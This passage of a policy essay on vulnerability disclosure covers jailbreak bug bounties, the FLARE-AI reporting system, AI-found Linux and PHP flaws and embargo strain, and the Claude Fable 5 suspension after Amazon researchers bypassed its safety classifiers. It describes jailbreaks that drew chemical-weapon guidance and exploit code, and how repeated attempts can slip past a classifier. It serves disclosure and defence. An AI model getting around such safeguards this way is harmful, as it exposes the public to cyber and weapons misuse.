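There are fewer channels for reporting other jailbreaks. OpenAI also opened a wider Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The program considers some unlisted flaws case by case but excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information anyone could find with a search engine. Those exclusions seem reasonable, given the NCSC's warning about the work of sorting reports. Google's AI bounty, which pays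 up to $30,000 for other flaws, excludes all jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, criticised these arrangements in AI Frontiers. Both find jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better terms, but they have also used the channels they describe. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the address xAI gave for such problems about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

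They suggested that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from answering, because a written record of a known danger could later help a victim prove negligence. This is plausible, but the one email may also have gone unanswered because too few people were handling the inbox.

Their complaint about secrecy is better supported, since the companies' own terms confirm it. Anthropic has a different policy for ordinary security flaws, which CyberScoop quoted: "We fully support researchers’ right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover." The company asks only to coordinate the timing. In mid-2026 it also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks that requires no NDA.

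Developers have a better case for long secrecy about jailbreaks than most software vendors have for long secrecy about their flaws. A patched jailbreak may still work on another company's model, or need only a small change to get past the new filter. The test questions could also show an attacker which information matters most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need to protect full prompts and harmful answers. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to warn governments and other affected developers. Neither would give an attacker a working jailbreak, provided the description is general enough.

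Barton-Cooper and Gleave also objected that developers grade the jailbreaks themselves. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion", while OpenAI gives smaller awards at its own discretion. Anyone who pays bounties has some interest in calling a flaw minor. People who find software flaws can usually publish them and let others judge, but a permanent NDA prevents this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore wanted developers to publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert, who would play a role similar to the panel that Cattell and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. They also called for year-round programmes that cover many kinds of harm. By then both companies' bounties for biological jailbreaks ran all year, but only for people they accepted.

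Google says it leaves out jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true if a developer can block a class quickly but needs years to remove the underlying weakness. In that case Google has no reason to refuse reports of jailbreaks, though it has reason not to promise a repair within 90 days.

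The feedback buttons are a poor substitute. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain how they had obtained it, and they received no acknowledgement. A separate legal form stated that Google might take no action.

### FLARE-AI and the route to CERT/CC

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wanted an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them, tell every affected developer and arrange publication. A group that included several of the people behind the safe harbour and coordination proposals had just released part of the machinery. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, described an open-source system that lets a finder write one report and send it to several recipients. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.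 They found five recurring problems:

1. Researchers often did not know where to report. Many had not heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
2. Each system accepted different kinds of flaw and sorted them into different categories, so finders had to read the rules closely and could still be unsure.
3. The forms asked for very different amounts of information, from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's. Most asked for the model's name but not for its exact version, or for the product through which the finder had reached it.
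4. Recipients seldom passed reports on. There was little evidence that developers told competitors, even when their models might share the flaw.
5. Few systems explained what to do with material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. A finder who attached the evidence could be committing a crime.

A FLARE-AI report begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system refers the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and finders can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. This is a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

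The finished report is machine-readable, so a recipient can sort it without retyping it. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model named in the report, and the finder chooses among them or downloads a copy. By default, FLARE-AI does not store the report, which avoids creating another central collection of unfixed flaws like those that critics of the EU's reporting rules feared. Each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

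CERT/CC is one of the organizations that accept these reports. It receives them through VINCE, a platform that the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse also uses. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team would review each report. If it merited action, they would contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models, and could issue a CVE number and a public note. An AI flaw would then be handled like a software flaw, if it fits the CVE definition and CERT/CC has enough staff. Katie Moussouris had doubted that CERT/CC had enough staff even for software flaws.

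The system opened on 1 July 2026 as what Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called a demo in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They said it delivered reports to only "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. The finder had to download the report and send it to any others on the list. They estimated that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more, so a reusable report may save some work even without automatic delivery.

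Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on FLARE-AI's design, but this did not oblige their companies to read the reports submitted through it. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as an early-stage project that depended on developers choosing to take part. Security researchers had tried prototypes on flaws they had found earlier and helped improve the form. Nobody had yet measured whether FLARE-AI led to more reports or faster fixes. A finder who had already submitted a jailbreak to Anthropic's or OpenAI's biological bounty would probably need that company's permission before using FLARE-AI to warn other developers.

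## AI-found software bugs and the strain on embargoes, 2025–2026

While AI companies were working out how to receive reports about their models, the models were helping to produce thousands of reports about other people's software. The familiar limit for keeping such a report secret is Project Zero's 90 days, which makes sense if four things are true:

1. Few people are looking for flaws in the same product.
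2. Nobody else is likely to find the flaw while the vendor is repairing it.
3. Attackers need days or weeks to write an exploit, even with a patch to study.
4. Vendors can repair flaws about as fast as finders report them.

Two Linux emergencies in spring 2026 and one that autumn in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, provided evidence on all four.

### Copy Fail

Copy Fail was a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux. Linux keeps recently used files in memory to avoid rereading them from the disk, and the flaw let any user overwrite four bytes of a file held there. A user could take control of the machine by altering a program that runs with an administrator's rights. An attacker needed an ordinary account first, so the danger was greatest on machines that many people share. Xint's *Copy Fail*, the finders' own page, presents a 732-byte exploit as working on every Linux distribution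 (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu) shipped since 2017, though the finders had tested only four.

Xint, a security company, found the flaw after its AI tool had scanned the kernel's encryption code for about an hour. That hour doesn't include the work of Taeyang Lee, one of Xint's researchers, who had suggested where to look. Even so, people had overlooked the flaw for almost nine years, and the same scan found other serious ones.

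Xint gave the kernel's security team a working exploit with its report, then published the exploit on 29 April 2026. The kernel developers had a patch by then, but most users get patches from their distribution, and nobody had told the distributions how urgent it was. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026) complained on behalf of the people who had to ship the patch, asking, "Is the kernel honestly proud of how this went?" The kernel team had given the flaw a severity score four days before publication, citing corrupted data and crashes but not an easy takeover.

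Two days earlier Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer who had criticised Intel's handling of Spectre, had written that nobody has to warn the team that assigns CVE numbers about a coming exploit. In the same thread, Shepherd (2026) quoted a developer on the kernel side who said the flaw had not stood out until its finder published an exploit to show off. The accusation of showing off has some basis, since Xint sells the scanner and advertises it on the Copy Fail page. But Xint had told the kernel team everything, and Xint's Brian Pak said the company had learned only afterwards that such details "don't automatically get forwarded downstream".

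AI shortened the search for the Copy Fail bug, but users were exposed because the people who had to deliver the fix did not know what it was for, which is a much older problem. Within days, Iranian attackers were using the bug to seize servers and flood other sites with traffic, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

### Dirty Frag

On 29 and 30 April, as Copy Fail became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately told the kernel's maintainers about two related flaws, together called Dirty Frag. Like Copy Fail, the flaws let an ordinary user take over a machine, but switching off the component behind Copy Fail did not protect against them. Kim wrote patches and sent them to the Linux networking developers' mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*.

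On 7 May Kim sent the details and an exploit to the Linux distributions' private mailing list, where everyone agreed to a five-day embargo. Within hours, somebody with no connection to Kim published the details and an exploit for one of the flaws. The distributions then agreed that Kim should publish everything. None of them had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. By the next day, Tok (2026) was explaining in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* how administrators could protect their systems without a patch.

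The Decoder attributed the leak to independent discovery. That is possible, but Kim's patches had been on a public list for about a week, and a reader could have worked out the flaw from them, as The Register had done with Meltdown. The remedy depends on the cause. A shorter embargo reduces the risk of independent discovery, while a patch that hides its purpose, like the DNS patch of 2008, reveals less to people who read the code.

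The decision to publish the second flaw is harder to judge. Nobody had leaked it, and it had no patch. But administrators who knew only about the first flaw would have left the component containing the second switched on, and anyone studying the leaked exploit might soon have found the related flaw.

### PHP2Shell

PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. In one of the two flaws known as PHP2Shell, a request that reached the limit at a particular moment left incomplete data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

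An outside audit had found the problem in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it to run code, and every possible fix risked slowing PHP down or breaking other people's software, so work on it repeatedly stalled. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of the team, addresses bug finders who have been checking for an answer every morning for three weeks.

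AI tools then made the danger clear. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. The researcher had worked through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) instead described OpenAI and Wiz as verifying Calif's discovery, so the four may not all have found the flaws independently.

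The repair became the PHP Foundation's top security priority and took 71 days, well within the 90-day limit. The flaw stayed secret until the last two days. Rumours began to circulate on social media on 19 October. Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working, which continued to spread after the firm deleted it. A forum user who did not know about the restrictions also broke the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

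PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but could not publish at once because distributors were still packaging the fix. In a public notice, which Redmond (2026) reprinted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, they told users to prepare but did not say what was wrong. They also reserved the right to release early if details leaked or attacks began.

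Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance like other distributors, shipped the fix to its customers on 21 October, before the embargo ended. Dan Lorenc, who runs the company, said that reports of working exploits justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Lorenc may well have been acting in good faith, but the unilateralist's curse can arise even when everyone does.

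### Precautions and attacks

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October rather than leave them exposed. Some administrators switched off upload features that an attacker might use, but PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard warned that only the patch would work. Large hosts could act quickly, and DreamHost soon reported that it had updated its entire network. Sites running PHP versions older than 8.2 had no official patch to install, because PHP no longer supports those versions. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

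Attackers had started before the release. Amazon found an attempt from 17 October on one of its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, according to a report collected in Tsai (2026), *PHP2Shell*. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw during the embargo, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reported that its own honeypots received their first suspicious request later, about 16 hours before the patch. Over 48 hours, OffSeq counted nine source addresses, very little traffic for a flaw with so many possible targets.

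The first confirmed break-in, shown in evidence dated 24 October, was into a honeypot run by Adel Karimi of Perplexity. Another security company, Dream, later described an apparently Chinese campaign that used AI and took over 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. Wiz had seen only a few attempts by late October. It knew of no public exploit that worked against any target, though partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against several.

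Those numbers are small compared with the 200,000 computers that WannaCry reached. The precautions probably helped, but the flaw is also harder to exploit on a busy server, because other visitors' requests keep rearranging the memory that the attacker has to hit, as the computer scientist Steve Bagley explained in a video that Tsai also lists. Honeypots get little traffic, so they are easier to break into than the sites they imitate.

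On 19 November, after the October patch, PHP fixed another seven critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete PHP2Shell repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). People who knew the code had worked urgently for ten weeks and still missed something, which is a reason for caution about demanding repairs within days.

### The odds of a second finder

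If independent finders discover a flaw at a constant average rate of one finder every 30 days, the chance that at least one discovers it within *d* days is 1 − e^(−*d*/30). For a 90-day embargo, this is 1 − e^−3, or about 95%.

The example's mean wait of 30 days is an assumption. The highest of the 2017 estimates, a 20% chance that an Android flaw is rediscovered within 90 days, implies a mean wait of about 400 days at a constant rate, so the example assumes rediscovery about thirteen times as fast. RAND's rate gave a chance of only 1.4% over 90 days.

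A second finder who also reports the flaw does users no harm. If one finder in ten would attack instead, hostile finders arrive once every 300 days on average, and the risk looks quite different:

| Length of embargo | Chance of another finder | Chance of a hostile finder |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 2% |
| 14 days | 37% | 5% |
| 30 days | 63% | 10% |
| 45 days | 78% | 14% |
| 90 days | 95% | 26% |

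Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk from a hostile finder by 16 percentage points, but users benefit only if the vendor has a patch by then. PHP would not have had one, so a 30-day deadline would have given every attacker the details 41 days before the fix, to protect users from a hostile finder who probably would not have appeared.

Recent evidence on the true rate consists mostly of striking cases. In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy goods for free. The shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Ten other reports in that time would mean about one every four days, far faster than the example assumes. But Anand told the story because it was unusual, and a payment trick on a public website is easier to find than a fault in an operating system. Red Hat has also seen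 duplicate reports of embargoed flaws but has not given a rate. The old figures are almost certainly too low for flaws that a common AI tool can find, and the 95% figure is not a measurement.

### Is the 90-day embargo dead?

Anand thinks so, and his strongest evidence is about the time after a patch is released. When React's developers published several security fixes, he used a language model to help compare the old and new code and had a working exploit in 30 minutes. The exploit could crash a test application on his own machine but not take it over. PHP2Shell is a counterexample, because attackers had the patch, a leaked video and AI tools, but there was still no general public exploit a week later. AI has made some exploits much faster to write, but the difficulty still varies widely from flaw to flaw.

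He wants vendors to treat every critical report as an emergency as soon as it arrives, finders to press for shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches immediately. The advice to administrators follows from the React experiment. The advice to vendors assumes they could repair bugs faster if they tried. That may be true of a large company that schedules repairs around its next release, but it was not true of PHP's developers, who had already made the repair their first priority.

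Open-source maintainers had debated the same problem on the oss-security mailing list in April. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, opened the thread by describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could trivially find anything a model had found, and to stop using embargoes for those flaws.

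Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied the same day, arguing that going public does not reduce the work. It turns every report into an emergency and makes maintainers drop whatever they were repairing, so it should be reserved for real emergencies. He also wanted to know how the finder had used AI. Many people can find a flaw that turns up on a small model running on a home computer, while a flaw that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find may stay secret for longer. This is a sensible way to sort reports, though a search that only a laboratory can afford this year may be cheap next year.

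The next day Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, gave a better argument for going public than the one based on rediscovery. Managing so many reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes before distributions had enough warning. Maintainers were also pasting secret reports into public AI services for help with fixes. If a report was public from the start, many more people could help fix the flaw.

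Others told Stanley that some business contracts forbid AI providers to learn from customers' prompts, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than the 90-day maximum for embargoes in his projects. So the fear that a model will learn a secret from one user and repeat it to another during an embargo seems exaggerated for now. But pasting the report into an outside service still gives a copy to another party that might leak it. Stanley decided to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public AI services during any embargo that is needed.

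Melissa Hathaway, the policy expert whose abstract Schneier reproduced, wants governments to coordinate the response. She calls for faster repairs, large-scale patch management and investment in automated repair before adversaries exploit the same flaws. Money for repairs would address the shortage that Stanley and Dahlman describe, but coordination alone would not, because reports would still go to the same few maintainers, however efficiently governments passed them along.

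The shortage may also be temporary. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's blog, argued that AI is mostly finding old mistakes of familiar kinds, and that it will find far fewer once vendors have fixed them. The slow decline that Ozment and Schechter measured in OpenBSD gives this some support. But Dahlman pointed out that language models now write a great deal of new code, and that only about half of the code they write in simple tests is both correct and secure. If so, AI is creating new flaws as well as finding existing ones.

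### Rules for flaws that a company's own models find

In June 2025, OpenAI published rules for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software, having already used its own systems to find zero-days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that would take longer to fix. OpenAI keeps the right to publish, for example when that is in the public interest. Open-ended timelines help overworked volunteers, but they also give vendors less reason to hurry.

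Anthropic expects the same growth in discoveries and has moved the other way. Reports it sends before the end of 2026 carry a 90-day deadline. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets these limits:

| Flaw | Deadline | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 days | 14 days |
| Any other severity | 45 days | 14 days |
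| Already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Extensions are for maintainers who are making progress and ask for more time. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline passes. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as moderate. Anthropic can also adjust any deadline for an exceptionally difficult repair, and it tries to notify every affected project before publishing a flaw that many share.

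If a patch arrives early, Anthropic aims to share details then, but it generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, called similar wording in the earlier policy contradictory. Anthropic probably means that it announces the flaw with the patch and explains it later, as Project Zero does. A month's delay will protect users less than it once did if attackers can reconstruct an exploit from the patch in an afternoon.

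The policy also covers bugs Anthropic finds with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it released only to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. The roughly 50 participants initially had to keep their own discoveries confidential. According to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*, Anthropic let them warn others in May 2026 if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Quartz (2026) linked the change to pressure from lawmakers, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who had written that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. Smaller organisations run much of the same software as the participants, so the original rule would have protected a few large companies first.

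### The backlog

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it looked like this:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

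About one in eight reported flaws had a patch. The true share may be a little higher, because the count includes only the patches Anthropic knows about, and many reports were recent. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms are not the main problem. But the firms concentrated on the most serious findings, and the confirmed flaws include some that someone else had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix.

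The outside firms had independently checked only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked it to. Mozilla had made such a request for its Firefox browser. While Anthropic was validating and submitting its first Firefox report, Claude found fifty more ways to crash the program, and a Mozilla researcher encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk. A well-staffed vendor can sort raw reports itself, but Anthropic's promise to agree on a manageable pace before sending large numbers helps a project with two volunteers more than any deadline would.

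Thousands of unpatched flaws also make a fixed deadline difficult to enforce. Less than three weeks after the public count went online, VulnCheck identified ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic revealing them, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Anthropic may have had good reasons in each case, since publication would have exposed users who had no patch, but letting deadlines pass without disclosure makes later ones less credible.

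The deadline also starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw. Outside firms had confirmed roughly 4,100 findings that Anthropic had not reported through them, partly for lack of capacity. For findings still waiting, Anthropic publishes only a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing anything now. A maintainer cannot tell from a hash that the flaw is in their project. If shorter deadlines lead Anthropic to send reports more slowly, some flaws will spend less time under embargo and more time in that queue, where only Anthropic and its contractors know about them.

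## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report, June–July 2026

Anthropic is the finder of the open-source flaws in that queue and decides when to tell each maintainer. In June 2026 it was instead the vendor, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Amazon called US officials about the bypass on a Thursday night, and by Friday night nobody could use the model.

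### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

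On the evening of 11 June, Amazon gave administration officials a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked to officials including the Treasury Secretary, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

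Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., using export controls to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

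Project Zero gives a vendor seven days to write a patch even when attackers are already using a flaw. The government, however, wanted Anthropic to withdraw the product, which a company can do within hours if it runs the model on its own servers.

### Whom Amazon told first

The public record does not show whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling the government. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on 15 June that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic or why it had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Axios only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

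On the day of the directive, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, so it had a copy by then. It also asked Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's first bounty programme, to review the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access, which implies that the company had some chance to respond. It is still unknown whether it had days or only hours.

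Amazon was an unusual finder because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. It had little need for a coordinator to get the vendor's attention. It also had a financial reason to keep the matter quiet, which makes a purely commercial motive for calling the White House less plausible, though still possible.

### What each side was judging

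The directive cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the government had offered only verbal evidence. Most of what is known about the officials' reasoning comes from unnamed people quoted in the press. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Kahn noted that Mythos was the first model to complete both test ranges that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. The public version had the same abilities behind a set of filters, so officials had some reason to worry about any flaw in those filters. The source who criticised Anthropic's response also spoke of a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

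Anthropic replied that the bypass gave access to nothing dangerous. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the harmful ones, and it thought Amazon's technique had got only requests within that margin past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

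Anthropic also said that testers, including the US government and the AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. This argument has theoretical support. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A government requirement for perfect safeguards would therefore be impossible to meet.

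Moussouris told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings justified. She thought the model had only done work that defenders need from it. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos that asked the government to lift the controls. The letter said that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". But Anthropic had picked Moussouris itself, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration distrusted her politically and that her involvement may have made matters worse. A coordinator that both sides trusted could have assessed the report without that difficulty.

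Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the technique itself would give them nothing new, because a weak model may find the same easy flaws as a strong one and still miss the hard ones. To answer the officials' worry, Anthropic also had to show that the technique did not unlock the model's rarer abilities. Anthropic said it unlocked none of them, and Moussouris's account of the report is consistent with that. The officials quoted in the press offered nothing specific in reply. On the public evidence, the report was a much better reason for an urgent inquiry than for a recall.

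Later evidence mildly supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers to copy it. But Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about two of those months, and the company could report only the misuse it had detected.

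### The new classifier and the return

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after weeks of negotiation between Anthropic, the White House and the Commerce Department, according to CyberScoop. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits a complaint someone made to Axios the day after the suspension, that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

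Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because the classifier only intercepts requests. Even if only 1% of attempts got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that any output that gets through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 attempts would also give the company more chances to detect the attacker through monitoring.

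The new classifier also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was right that a fix would make the model less useful, but the 99% figure suggests that she was too pessimistic about blocking this particular technique. The figure is weak evidence about how well the classifier will block the next one.

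The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, was the best candidate for a neutral judge. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general judgement to CAISI. If Anthropic reported that judgement fairly, testers in the department that imposed the controls thought highly of Fable 5's original safeguards.

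Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, notify officials when it learns of a significant jailbreak, and take part in the federal clearinghouse for software flaws. Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises as an attempt to address security concerns before they delay another release. They also change the order of disclosure, since the vendor should now tell the government about a serious jailbreak whether or not the finder does.

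### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Security teams have long rated software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no common scale, so developers had no agreed way to decide which reports were urgent, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to step in. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking and scores each on four axes.

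| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack requires | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
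| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The first axis, capability gain, concerns skill at hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill at handling the model. A jailbreak that only a very patient prompter can reproduce might still give that person an expert-level exploit.

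The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

For every other jailbreak, the total score sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. They might raise it because no fix is likely soon, because the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another one, or because of a single alarming output. For example, an unreliable technique might work only once but reveal an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It would earn few points for breadth or ease, so the total would understate the danger.

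The minimum also stops a developer from lowering the rating of an embarrassing result after calculating it. It doesn't stop the developer from giving low scores on the individual axes, and a zero for capability gain is enough to remove a finding from the scale. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain. Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would presumably have been rated CJS-0. An official who believed that Mythos was uniquely dangerous would have disputed the capability gain score, and the scale has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

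### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j component that an Alibaba engineer found in 2021. In its example, a jailbreak gets a model to discover this flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find it in December 2021, so the attacker gains a great deal and the jailbreak rates as severe. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, but graders could still raise the level because of what it had found.

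If someone jailbroke a present-day model and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero and the scoring would stop at CJS-0, because Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools already available to attackers have changed.

This is a sensible way to decide which report an engineer should open first, but it works less well as a guide to what developers should fix. The comparison includes other companies' models, so if three developers sell models that share a weakness, each can score a jailbreak of its own model at zero because attackers could turn to the other two. Attackers would be worse off if all three repaired the weakness, but the scores give no developer a reason to go first. A low score also doesn't mean that the ability is harmless, since Log4Shell still endangers any unpatched server.

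### How the finder changes the score

A jailbreak's discoverability score depends partly on what the finder does. A technique scores zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score once it is public, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity level without any change in the model. That matches experience with software, where attacks multiply after publication, and it gives careful finders credit for keeping quiet.

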